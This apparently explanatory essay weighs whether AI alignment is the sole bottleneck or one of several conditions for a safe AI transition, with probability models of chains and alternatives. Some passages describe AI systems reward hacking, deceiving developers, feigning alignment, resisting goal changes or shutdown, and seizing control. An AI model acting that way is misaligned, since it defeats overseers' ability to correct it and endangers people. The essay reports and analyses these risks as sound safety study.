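# Is alignment the one bottleneck for a safe AI transition, or one of several necessary conditions?

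## What the two models claim

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems go from assisting people to outperforming them at most work, including the research that produces new AI systems. Many people who study this period think it could end in catastrophe. The best-known work to prevent this is technical alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its designers intend and being able to tell that it does. People who worry about catastrophe disagree about how much of the danger alignment would remove. Some think it is the only bottleneck to a safe transition, so work on it matters more than work on anything else. Others think it is one of several necessary conditions. The answer affects where researchers, funders and governments should put their effort.

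Suppose a research group published an alignment method tomorrow that worked reliably on the strongest systems anyone could build. The two models differ on what else would have to go right for the AI transition to be safe.

### Five conditions

The method imagined in the thought experiment would prevent both the modest technical alignment failures of current models and far worse ones, in any system to which a developer applied it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, lists some of the current failures in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026): dishonesty, disobeyed instructions, and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but misses its purpose. Barak does not think today's models covertly pursue long-term goals of their own. He also discusses AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which each generation of AI helps to build and align the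 next, until one generation deceives its developers and makes its successor even less trustworthy.

But developers would have to apply it. Adoption is a separate condition because making a system safe usually requires extra money, delay or lost performance, known as the alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while the maximum tax destroys all of an aligned system's usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. Real methods presumably fall somewhere between. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine AI companies, reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company without such a team could fail to adopt a published method because nobody there is responsible for applying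 it.

Security means protecting the models, above all their weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to remove the behaviour its developer instilled. If a hostile state's hackers stole the weights of a carefully aligned model, they could make it dangerous for a small fraction of what it cost to build.

Governance means the rules and institutions, inside and outside companies, that determine who may build and deploy powerful systems, for what purposes, and who can stop them. In its index, the Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Barak worries about a government that staffs its agencies with AI systems, which would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to go after the government's opponents. Better alignment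 does not obviously help with this problem, and could make such a government more effective.

The last condition is that rival companies or states can coordinate, accepting together a burden that none of them would accept alone. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Even if a method added only a tenth to the effort of building a system, every developer in a close race would still have a reason to skip it.

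Stephen Casper's *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (2022) divides the problem differently. It starts from whatever set of actors ends up controlling transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to do catastrophic harm. These actors must keep out anyone who would cause havoc, want a good future, stay in place without decaying or being overthrown, and succeed at alignment. The world must also be able to survive the disasters that happen anyway. Only one of these five conditions is alignment, as in the list above, but the two lists don't match. Casper treats coordination as one of the obstacles to keeping bad actors out, and lists resilience to disasters separately. The number of conditions therefore depends partly on how a writer divides the problem, which matters once anyone assigns probabilities to them.

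### Necessary, sufficient and binding

People arguing about bottlenecks often confuse three claims. A condition is necessary if the transition cannot be safe without it. It is sufficient if meeting it guarantees a safe transition. It is the binding constraint if improving it now would raise the chance of a safe transition more than improving anything else would.

A vaccination campaign shows the difference between a necessary condition and a bottleneck. The campaign needs doses, refrigerated transport and nurses, and none of these is sufficient alone. If doses are sitting in a cold warehouse because there is nobody to inject them, nurses are the bottleneck, and adding more doses saves no one. Once there are enough nurses, the bottleneck moves, perhaps to transport.

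The easiest claim about alignment to attack is that it is sufficient for a safe transition. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent AI agents and can safely draw on their main abilities without having lost control. Carlsmith calls even this demanding standard "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control. A rogue system might already be loose, the actor with the solution might have too little power compared with more reckless ones, or the solution might be too slow or costly for developers to keep using while they race.

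Alignment may not be necessary for a safe transition. Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from avoiding it by never building superintelligent agents, and from handling it by building them but using them only for a narrow set of tasks or under tight restrictions. If governments could stop everyone from building such agents, they would not need to know how to align them. These paths are disjunctive, meaning any one of them would be enough. Solving alignment is necessary only if the other two are unavailable, and people who call it necessary have usually concluded that someone will build superintelligent agents whatever happens.

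Proving that alignment is necessary would not be enough to show that the next researcher or the next million dollars should go to it. Doses were also necessary in the vaccination campaign, but that alone did not make them the bottleneck. The case for directing extra resources to alignment has to show that alignment is the bottleneck, which depends on how far along the other conditions are and how easily extra effort would advance them.

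The choice between targeted and broad work depends on the same question. Targeted work, such as alignment research or screening synthetic DNA orders to guard against engineered pandemics, addresses one condition or hazard. Broad work improves several conditions at once, through better institutions, a public that understands what AI can do, or more time. Casper sorts most safety strategies into making safer AI easier to build, making less safe AI harder to build, and responding to problems as they arise. Casper does not regard work on healthy institutions and good research paradigms as direct work, and so mentions it only in passing. Ranking direct work above this broader work looks sensible if one condition is the bottleneck, but it may be backwards if five conditions are all shaky.

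The boundary between the two kinds of work is blurry. Barak argues that technical safety, the standard example of targeted work, would help in nearly every bad scenario, because governments and the bodies that oversee them also need AI they can trust. Some measures that sound broad help meet one condition but make another harder to meet. For example, restricting the strongest models to a few approved users makes misuse harder but concentrates power in those users.

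### What "alignment" and "safe" can mean

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the bottleneck, because they define these words differently.

The narrow sense of alignment comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Because this definition concerns motive, an assistant that buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believes the employer likes apples. An aligned AI can also make moral errors, or even build an unaligned AI by mistake while trying to build an aligned one. The definition does not require the operator to be decent, so an AI that faithfully serves a terrorist is aligned. Ajeya Cotra makes the same distinction in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, but refers to designers instead of operators. She writes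 that perfectly aligned AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, and that this is not enough to make AI good for the world.

In the wide sense, an aligned AI acts on good values. Carlsmith's version, "complete alignment", asks for superintelligent systems that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith doubts that this is necessary to get the main benefits of superintelligence. Others think the narrow and wide senses are hard to separate in practice. A comment under *New blog planned obsolescence* argues that an AI powerful enough to automate science will cause a catastrophe unless it has a detailed grasp of what people consider good, and that anyone who could build that grasp into a machine would already have done most of the work of building a benevolent ruler. If that is right, systems can't stably be obedient and hugely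 powerful while having no ethics, and solving alignment would also solve many of the other problems of the transition.

People also disagree about how much an alignment method must withstand. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 essay by the LessWrong writer plex, contrasts AI products that do roughly what users ask with minds that would stay safe after becoming far more capable than people. A well-behaved system fails the essay's strict test for alignment in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks other models' safeguards and sets those models to dangerous research. One reader objected that a model's own guardrails need not prevent this, since states could watch for dangerous AI projects much as they watch for nuclear weapons. Both agree that somebody has to prevent the harm, but plex counts that task as part of alignment and the objector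 counts it as governance, so they arrive at different numbers of necessary conditions.

"Safe" can be read just as broadly. Carlsmith uses it only to mean avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. The definition is deliberately narrow. If a dictator orders an AI general to invade a neighbour, or a cult builds an AI to destroy the world, and the AI obeys, the result is terrible but is not a loss of control.

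Barak asks more broadly how the transition might go very badly for the United States or for humanity, and describes five overlapping kinds of answer. People might use AI for a catastrophic attack, AI systems might escape human control, a few people might take power inside a democracy, or authoritarian states might gain the upper hand over democratic ones. The fifth is the "hot mess", an accumulation of lesser failures with no single cause, and Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely take this form. In one illustration, job losses turn the public against AI, and a less than catastrophic terrorist attack frightens the American government into reserving new models for the labs and national security. China then begins a secret programme of its own, and one side strikes while it believes it is ahead. Misaligned models play only a minor part in this story.

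Another choice is how long safety has to last. Casper wants an end to perpetual risk. A reader of Casper's post replied that solving alignment would remove the catastrophic risk from AI itself and leave an unknown amount of time before the next destructive technology. In the reader's view, governing a world full of such technologies is a general political problem that the AI safety community has no special duty to solve. Someone who shares that view can accept nearly everything Casper says about the long run and still put alignment first.

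How "aligned" and "safe" are defined can settle the answer in advance. If "aligned" means acting on good values and "safe" means no AI takeover, alignment is close to sufficient by definition, provided that every powerful system has it. But it is insufficient by definition if "aligned" means obedient and "safe" means that the transition goes well for most people, because obedient systems serve whoever gives the orders. A comment on *What success looks like*, a post describing good outcomes, raises an intermediate case in which the first aligned systems might belong to well-meaning people who have no idea what to do with them.

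### The two models

The single-bottleneck model says that one condition limits the chance of a safe transition, and that progress elsewhere adds little until that condition is met. In the usual version, that condition is alignment. Even a company with excellent governance, perfect security and friendly rivals would be in danger if it could not control its AI. Supporters can also argue that solving alignment makes the other problems easier. They can cite Carlsmith, who does not support the model in this simple form but says that safe superintelligent systems could help to improve governance and coordination, counter the risks created by reckless developers, and design the next generation of AI.

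In the many-conditions, or conjunctive, model, several separate conditions must all hold, and a failure in any of them can ruin the outcome. Solving alignment removes one way to fail but leaves the others. Progress on one condition can even do harm if the others lag behind. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it, but not safe enough to benefit society, because other people bear part of the damage when it fails.

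The single bottleneck could be something other than alignment, such as political will, meaning decision-makers' willingness to make sacrifices to reduce AI risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. If he is right that the risk depends so heavily on how hard people try, political will may be the bottleneck. This is still a single-bottleneck view, but funders who held it would spend their money quite differently.

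The two models are partly compatible. All five conditions could be necessary while one is so far behind that it deserves most of the next year's effort. The dispute is about how uneven the conditions are, whether they fail separately or together, and whether success on one would help achieve the others.

No single kind of evidence can settle this. Mathematics can show how much an improvement in one condition is worth under given assumptions, but the assumptions must come from elsewhere. Theoretical arguments give reasons to expect that one condition dominates or that several matter, including for systems nobody has built yet. Surveys and changes in published opinion show what well-informed people believe and what changed their minds, but this doesn't show that they are right. Experiments can measure whether stacked safeguards fail independently, but only on existing models. The conduct of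 AI companies is the most direct evidence on adoption, since it shows whether developers use the techniques they already have. Incidents and government interventions show which condition failed in a particular case, but there are few of them and the worst kind has not happened. Scenario studies address that gap by working through events in order, and they are useful mainly for showing how the bottleneck might change from one stage of the transition to the next.

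## The arithmetic of bottlenecks, chains and alternatives

The two models differ partly in how conditions combine. Two people can assign the same chances of success to alignment, adoption and the other conditions, yet disagree about where to spend the next million dollars because they combine those chances differently.

One example can illustrate all the rules. Suppose technical alignment has a 0.3 chance of succeeding, adoption 0.6, coordination 0.5 and security 0.8. Leaving out governance keeps the calculations short. These inputs, like those in the later examples, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A "point" below means one percentage point, so alignment gains a point when its chance of success rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

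### The weakest link

Under the minimum rule, overall success equals the lowest number, here alignment's 0.3. Each point gained on alignment raises success by a point, while better adoption, coordination or security adds nothing. This is the purest form of the single-bottleneck model, but even here alignment stops being the only bottleneck when it reaches 0.5, the same level as coordination. Beyond that, success rises only if both improve, and beyond 0.6 adoption must improve too. Someone who accepts the minimum rule and these numbers should therefore expect to stop putting alignment first after it has gained 20 points.

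The economist Jack Hirshleifer brought this rule into the theory of public goods, which are things like flood defences that benefit everyone regardless of who paid. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. His 1983 paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases. The amount of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution, as when each household maintains its own stretch of a flood wall and the water comes in at the lowest stretch. The amount of a best-shot good is the largest contribution, as when many people attempt something that will benefit everyone if any one of them succeeds.

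Hirshleifer's links are people, whereas the links in the AI example are conditions, but his distinction also applies to AI developers. Finding an alignment method is close to a best-shot good, since everyone can use the method once one laboratory finds and publishes it. Applying the method is closer to a weakest-link good if a single careless developer with a powerful system could cause a catastrophe. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with goods for which contributions simply add up, people undersupply best-shot goods more severely and weakest-link goods much less. Each contributor to a best-shot good can wait for somebody else to succeed, while a contributor who falls short on a weakest-link good makes the result worse for everyone, including themselves. That suggests alignment research needs outside funding more than adoption does. Adoption could still fall short, though, because a developer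 who doubts the danger has little reason to apply the method.

### Chains

If all four conditions must hold, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the overall chance is the product of their chances, 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.072. Improving any condition therefore raises the overall chance, though not equally. If P is the overall chance and p is the chance of one condition, raising p by one percentage point raises P by P/p points. That is 0.24 of a point for alignment, 0.144 for coordination, 0.12 for adoption and 0.09 for security. Alignment still comes first because it is the weakest condition, but improving it adds less than twice as much as improving coordination.

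Perfect alignment would raise the overall chance of success only to 0.24, a limit that people who hold the many-conditions model tend to stress. Their opponents can reply that this more than triples the chance of success, while perfect coordination would only double it and perfect adoption or security would raise it by less.

Broad work looks good under the product rule because its gains compound. A programme that improved each of the four chances by 5% of its present value would raise the overall chance of success by 21.6%, since 1.05 multiplied by itself four times is about 1.216. To match that, alignment alone would have to improve by 21.6%, from 0.30 to about 0.365. The comparison makes broad work look better than it should in one respect, because a 5% improvement requires more percentage points when the starting chance is higher. The broad programme would have to add 11 points in total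 across the four conditions, while the alignment project would have to add only 6.5. If each point takes the same effort in every condition, the alignment project achieves the same result with less effort.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is the standard economic treatment of such chains. The title refers to the seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer multiplies together the quality of the work at every task in a production process. A worker of quality 0.95 might, for example, do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. The model assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that an employer can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Small differences in quality then produce large differences in output. With ten tasks, workers of quality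 0.95 deliver about 60% of the maximum value, and workers of quality 0.90 deliver about 35%.

In Kremer's model, an improvement at one task is also worth more when the other tasks are done well, so firms whose other staff are excellent will bid the most for an excellent worker. Likewise, in the AI example, raising adoption from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the value of a point on alignment from 0.24 to 0.36, which gives alignment researchers a reason to want adoption work to succeed. The better adoption raises overall success by half whether alignment stands at 0.3 or at 0.9, which undercuts the claim that progress elsewhere adds little until alignment works. But the gain is 3.6 percentage points in the first case and 10.8 in the second, so the single-bottleneck intuition is still partly right under the product rule, because progress elsewhere adds more points when alignment is higher.

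People are not good at reasoning about products of probabilities. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because 9% of 40% is larger than 4% of 80%. In the paper's experiments, 2,072 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they gave too little to the risks with the worst odds of survival and spread the budget too evenly. Telling them by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance of survival did not help. Policymakers might do better than these members of the public, but if they don't, advice to do a bit of everything will sound more sensible to them than the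 product rule warrants.

Improving the weakest condition has much less of an advantage over improving the others when all the chances are high. In an online discussion of the study, a reader pointed out that if every risk is small, the gains from reducing them roughly add up. Elga agreed, and calculated that with survival chances of 90% and 99%, raising the weaker one by a percentage point is worth only 10% more than raising the stronger one by the same amount. If the weaker chance is 80%, it is worth about 24% more. So two people who both accept the product rule can disagree about bottlenecks simply because one is more optimistic. Someone who puts every condition above 90% should mostly work on whichever is easiest to improve.

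### Alternatives

Disjunctive paths combine by a different rule. Suppose building aligned superintelligent agents has a 0.3 chance of working, and an enforced agreement not to build them has a 0.5 chance. If the two routes are independent, the transition fails only when both fail. The chance of success is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.5) = 0.65.

Adding a point to the weaker route raises P by half a point, while adding a point to the stronger route raises it by 0.7. Improving one route helps only when the other fails, and the weaker route fails more often. This reverses the product rule, under which a point is worth most on the weakest condition. Kremer mentions the same reversal for a pilot with a backup, where a good backup makes the first pilot's skill less important.

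Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply this reasoning to three layers of defence. A threat causes extinction only if people fail to prevent it, then fail to stop it from becoming a global catastrophe, and then fail to survive that catastrophe and recover. Extinction risk is the product of the three chances of failure, so halving any one of them halves the risk. The paper also gives a reason to neglect some weak layers. After a large asteroid has struck, there may be almost no way to keep the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on securing food production. Planners can give up on a hopeless layer because the others may still prevent extinction, but they can't give up on a link in a chain, because the chain fails if any link does.

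Realistic plans combine chains and alternatives. The four-condition chain has a 0.072 chance of success. If we add a separate route with a 0.2 chance, in which governments prevent anyone from building superintelligent agents at all, the overall chance of success rises to about 0.26. Raising alignment's chance by one percentage point now adds 0.19 points to overall success, down from 0.24. Raising the new route's chance by one point adds 0.93, nearly five times as much. This comparison overstates the new route's advantage, because that route would have its own necessary conditions. If it requires governments to agree (0.4) and then to enforce the agreement (0.5), an extra point on agreement adds 0.46 and an extra point on enforcement adds 0.37. Both are still more than alignment's 0.19, mainly because the new route has two conditions and the original chain has four.

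Someone who sees no realistic chance of preventing superintelligent agents will set the second route's probability to zero, and a point on alignment is then worth 0.24 again. In this example, the choice depends more on whether a second route exists than on whether alignment's own chance is 0.3 or 0.4, because a point on alignment is worth the same at either value.

### Rules in between

The three pillars model of how to avoid deploying unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds scores instead of multiplying chances. The pillars are technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that might deploy such a system. The model assumes that an unaligned AGI, once deployed, would almost certainly kill everyone. To avoid that, humanity needs a total of 100 points across the pillars, which could be split 33, 33 and 34 or 90,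 5 and 5. Each pillar also has a minimum, since developers must still adopt even an easy alignment method.

Above those minimums, a strong pillar can make up for weak ones. If researchers stumbled on a complete solution to alignment that adapts easily to new systems and sent it to every laboratory, the world could get by with poor leadership and intense competition. Or if the United States and China both recognised the danger and refused to deploy for decades, researchers would have time to develop a solution that hardly anyone is working on today.

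Because of the threshold, the value of extra work depends on the total. If the total were known to be 60, five more points would achieve nothing by themselves, while at 97 they would decide the outcome. Nobody knows the total, so the value of a point is the chance that it will be decisive, and that chance is the same for every pillar. A funder who believed the model would first bring each pillar up to its minimum and then buy points wherever they were cheapest. The scoring is rough, and it is not obvious what half a success at coordination would look like. The pillars also affect each other. A reliable way to read an AI's mind might earn 60 points for alignment and, with little further effort, another 60 for deployment decisions, since anyone could see whether a system was aligned.

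Economists have a formula that covers the minimum, the product and the sum as special cases. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow about substituting capital for labour. For four conditions at levels a, b, c and d, all with equal weight, it is

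M = [(a^r + b^r + c^r + d^r) / 4]^(1/r).

M is an index of overall progress, not strictly a probability. The number r sets how easily progress on one condition makes up for a lack of it on another. At r = 1 the formula is a plain average, which is the sum divided by four. As r approaches 0 it becomes the fourth root of the product, which ranks options just as the product does. As r falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), runs from infinity for the sum, through 1 for the product, to 0 for the minimum. With the example's numbers, a point on alignment is worth (0.8/0.3)^(1 − r) times as much as a point on security:

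| Rule | r | Overall level M | Value of a point on alignment, in points on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (as an average) | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Product (as a fourth root) | 0 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| In between | −1 | 0.48 | 7.1 |
| In between | −5 | 0.39 | about 360 |
| Minimum | minus infinity | 0.30 | no number is enough |

Cornes and Hartley (2006) use a general version of this formula to study voluntary contributions to public goods. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the original weakest-link paper, uses another method to cover cases between the sum and the minimum. He ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Giving every contribution full weight produces the sum, while giving full weight to the smallest and none to the rest produces the minimum.

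How the broad programme and the alignment project from the product example compare depends on r. The broad programme improves all four conditions by 5%, the alignment project improves alignment by 21.6%, and under the product rule they tie. Under the sum rule, the broad programme adds about 2.8 points to the average, nearly twice the alignment project's 1.6. Under the minimum rule, the broad programme adds only 1.5 points, because only its effect on alignment counts, while the alignment project adds 6.5, more than four times as much.

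Estimating r is hard even with good data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how well computing power and researchers' labour substitute for each other. One version of the model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing power and labour are easy substitutes. Another version, which measures computing power by the number of experiments it can run at the scale of the most advanced models, gives an elasticity indistinguishable from zero, so neither is much use without the other. There are no comparable data for alignment, adoption, coordination and security.

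Economists who model AI and growth also disagree about how much bottlenecks matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which hard-to-improve tasks hold back growth even after AI automates many others. It also describes a model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models why some countries are so much richer than others. In its model, inputs to production are hard to replace, so a problem anywhere in the chain can sharply reduce output, but consumers can easily switch between finished goods. Similarly, there may be several alternative routes to a safe AI transition, each with conditions that are hard to replace.

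### Conditions that succeed or fail together

The figure of 0.072 was calculated by treating the four conditions as independent. Without that assumption, the four chances in the example show only that the chance of overall success is between zero and 0.3, the lowest of the four. It reaches 0.3 only if every world that succeeds at alignment also succeeds at everything else. It could be zero, if every possible world fails at something. The minimum rule therefore describes a chain whose links are as tightly correlated as possible.

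The conditions are probably somewhat correlated, because a world with careful governments and developers will probably do several things well. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the world is competent in this sense. In a competent world, each of three conditions has a 0.9 chance of being met; otherwise, each has a 0.2 chance. Each condition then has an overall chance of 0.48, and multiplying three of those gives 0.11. But the chance that all three hold is 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.2³, or about 0.30, nearly three times as high. Anyone who lists the things that must go right and multiplies their separate chances can make the outlook seem much worse than their own beliefs imply.

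Multiplication still works if each number is the chance of a success given the earlier successes. In this example those chances are 0.48, then about 0.73, then about 0.85. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define their second and third layers conditionally, so their formula does not need the layers to be independent.

Raising the chance of a competent world by one percentage point, from 0.40 to 0.41, raises the chance of overall success by 0.72 points. Raising the chance of meeting one condition by a point in both kinds of world adds only 0.35 points. Broad work that makes the world more competent is thus worth about twice as much per point as targeted work on one condition. The targeted work also depends heavily on competence, since about 93% of its value comes from competent worlds.

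Correlation can also mislead people about how much solving alignment would achieve. Suppose alignment is one of the three conditions. If we learn that it has been solved, the chance that all three succeed should rise to 0.62, because the success is evidence that the world is competent. If a lucky breakthrough instead guaranteed alignment in both kinds of world, the chance would rise only to 0.35, because the breakthrough would not make the world more competent. A supporter of the single-bottleneck model could therefore be right that worlds with solved alignment mostly turn out well and still overrate the effect of solving it.

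Solving alignment would help more if it also caused progress on the other conditions. In the four-condition chain, perfect alignment alone raises the probability of success to 0.24. If it also raised adoption from 0.6 to 0.8 and coordination from 0.5 to 0.7, perhaps because developers find it easier to agree on a method that works, the probability would reach 0.45. The case for putting alignment first is much stronger with evidence of such effects.

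### What a point costs

The value of effort is the value of a point multiplied by the number of points the effort gains. Under the product rule, a point on alignment is worth more than twice a point on security, but if it takes three times as much effort to gain, the same effort is worth more on security.

Elga and colleagues prove that, under the product rule, the best way to divide a budget depends on the ratio of each condition's present chance to the amount the whole budget would add to it. The condition with the lowest ratio gets money first. Suppose the budget could raise alignment by 12 points, adoption by 30, or either coordination or security by 10. The ratios are 2.5 for alignment, 2 for adoption, 5 for coordination and 8 for security, so adoption gets money first even though alignment has a lower present chance. Spending half the budget on adoption raises its ratio to match alignment's,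 and the two then share the rest equally. With three quarters of the money on adoption and a quarter on alignment, the overall chance of success rises from 0.072 to about 0.109. Spending everything on alignment would raise it to 0.101.

This calculation assumes that the last dollar spent on a condition achieves as much as the first, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic in most cases. *When causes multiply* instead divides money in proportion to how much a 1% increase in spending on each cause would improve the outcome. Suppose 1% more spending on alignment would raise overall success by 0.3%, and 1% more on coordination would raise it by 0.1%. If those percentages hold at every level of spending, alignment should get three times as much money as coordination, regardless of which has the lower chance of success. If alignment already gets ten times as much, the next dollar should go to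 coordination.

Diminishing returns also make the size of the budget important. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a small budget may run out before it exhausts the best opportunities in one layer of defence, while a large one should usually cover all three. They leave open whether it is better at the margin to work on specific risks, on groups of risks, or on underlying factors such as bad global governance. Under the product rule, funders can compare small improvements by adding up the percentage gains each option would bring for the same money. A programme that improves all four conditions by 1% is about as good as a project that improves alignment alone by 4%. If the programme helps only two conditions, it has to improve each by 2% to match the alignment project.

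## The argument that alignment is the one constraint

People who put alignment first think the conditions for a safe transition have very uneven chances of being met, and that solving alignment would take care of most of the others. Their reasons are scattered over many essays and comments, several of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since the early 2000s. Put together, they make an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, including science, business and war. It has four premises:

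1. A misaligned superintelligence would be fatal, however well everything else went.
2. An aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems.
3. Alignment is the hardest condition to meet and the slowest to speed up.
4. Success on the other conditions does not make alignment easier.

The conclusion is that the next researcher or the next million dollars should go to alignment. People often reach this conclusion in fewer steps. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding writes that some altruists take a "rather quick step" from believing that AI will dominate the future to believing that technical safety research aimed at fast takeoffs is the best response. Vinding considers the second belief under-argued but doesn't call it unreasonable.

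### Why misalignment would be fatal

Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that the danger comes from the nature of ambitious plans, not from malice or self-awareness. Most plans that would achieve a superhuman feat of technology, such as running a digital copy of a human brain at high speed, would, he says, include gathering resources and removing anyone who might interfere, because these steps help with almost any hard goal. People use resources and can interfere, so carrying out a typical plan would kill them. Bensinger expects current training methods to produce systems whose plans resemble ones picked at random from this set more than ones a civilisation of brilliant humans would write.

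Developers also couldn't count on fixing the mistake afterwards, because a system that persistently pursues a goal will treat any attempt to change that goal or switch the system off as an obstacle. MIRI's *The Problem* gives this as a reason developers can't always improve such a system step by step. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

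In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to people having to succeed at alignment on the "first critical try". He would expect them to solve it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems help only if the results carry over to stronger ones, and some problems may appear only in the stronger ones. For example, an AI may start pretending to be more aligned than it is only once it is capable enough to deceive its developers.

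Accepting the point about the first try doesn't require sharing MIRI's pessimism. A researcher whom Tom Reed interviewed thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman. How decisive that transition is depends partly on the speed of takeoff, since a slow takeoff would bring more warnings and more chances to correct course.

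All this shows that a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster, but it makes alignment necessary only if somebody is going to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues separately that somebody will. The chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the strongest actors all hold back, a weaker one will still get there later. Building a safe but weak system would not stop the others either. Yudkowsky concludes that the first group to succeed must use its AI for a "pivotal act", one large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. Any system capable of that could also kill everyone, so it would have to be aligned.

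Yudkowsky allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. In 2022 he treated this as unachievable. MIRI's own governance researchers have since proposed something close to it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep the AI applications that are already safe.

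### Why alignment would be nearly enough

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) give the clearest statement of the claim that an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems, though they reject it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine a sceptic who sees no point in preparing for anything except alignment. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, making the other challenges irrelevant, while people can ask an aligned one to solve them. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this the "all or nothing" view in its summary of the paper.

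Let a be the chance that the superintelligence is aligned, and s the chance that everything else goes well if it is. If somebody will certainly build a superintelligence and misalignment is always fatal, then alignment is necessary for a safe transition, and the chance of a safe transition is a × s. If aligned AI can also solve the remaining problems, s is close to 1 and alignment is nearly sufficient.

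A pessimist about alignment might put the chance of solving it (a) at 0.1, and the chance that everything else goes well if it is solved (s) at 0.9. The chance of a safe transition is then 0.09. Perfecting everything except alignment would raise it only to 0.10, while perfecting alignment would raise it to 0.90.

The advantage shrinks if either claim fails. Suppose aligned AI helps much less with the rest, so that s is 0.3. Alignment is still necessary, but perfecting it would leave a 70% chance of disaster. Or suppose alignment is nearly sufficient but not necessary, because governments have an even chance of stopping anyone from building a superintelligence. Raising their chance of stopping it by one percentage point then raises the overall chance of a safe transition by 0.91 of a point, while raising the chance of alignment by one point adds only 0.45.

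Even if alignment is necessary and nearly sufficient for a safe transition, the case for funding it first also requires that it be tractable, meaning that extra effort would achieve something. Defenders of the argument disagree sharply about whether it is.

### Hard, slow and perhaps hard to buy

Alignment may be the hardest condition for several reasons. Bensinger points to the history of computer security and safety-critical software, where robust versions of a program arrive long after fragile ones, if they arrive at all. The problem is worse for modern AI because its developers do not understand its inner workings and are racing against less careful competitors. Bensinger also quotes Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, who thinks alignment is difficult mainly because of his experience working on it.

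Yudkowsky compares today's alignment field to the early decades of neural networks, when most researchers used a fragile mathematical function called a sigmoid. A far simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better, but researchers took decades to discover and popularise it. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The solutions might be simple but could still take longer to find than we have.

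Some of that time may be impossible to compress. Suppose aligning a superintelligence takes 600 person-years of experiments, which many people can share, and three conceptual advances of ten years each, each depending on the one before. Six hundred new researchers could do the experiments in a year, but the whole job would still take thirty years.

This is a problem for the alignment-first argument. If alignment work takes a long time to speed up, that is a good reason to have started early, but it doesn't suggest that another million dollars would achieve much now.

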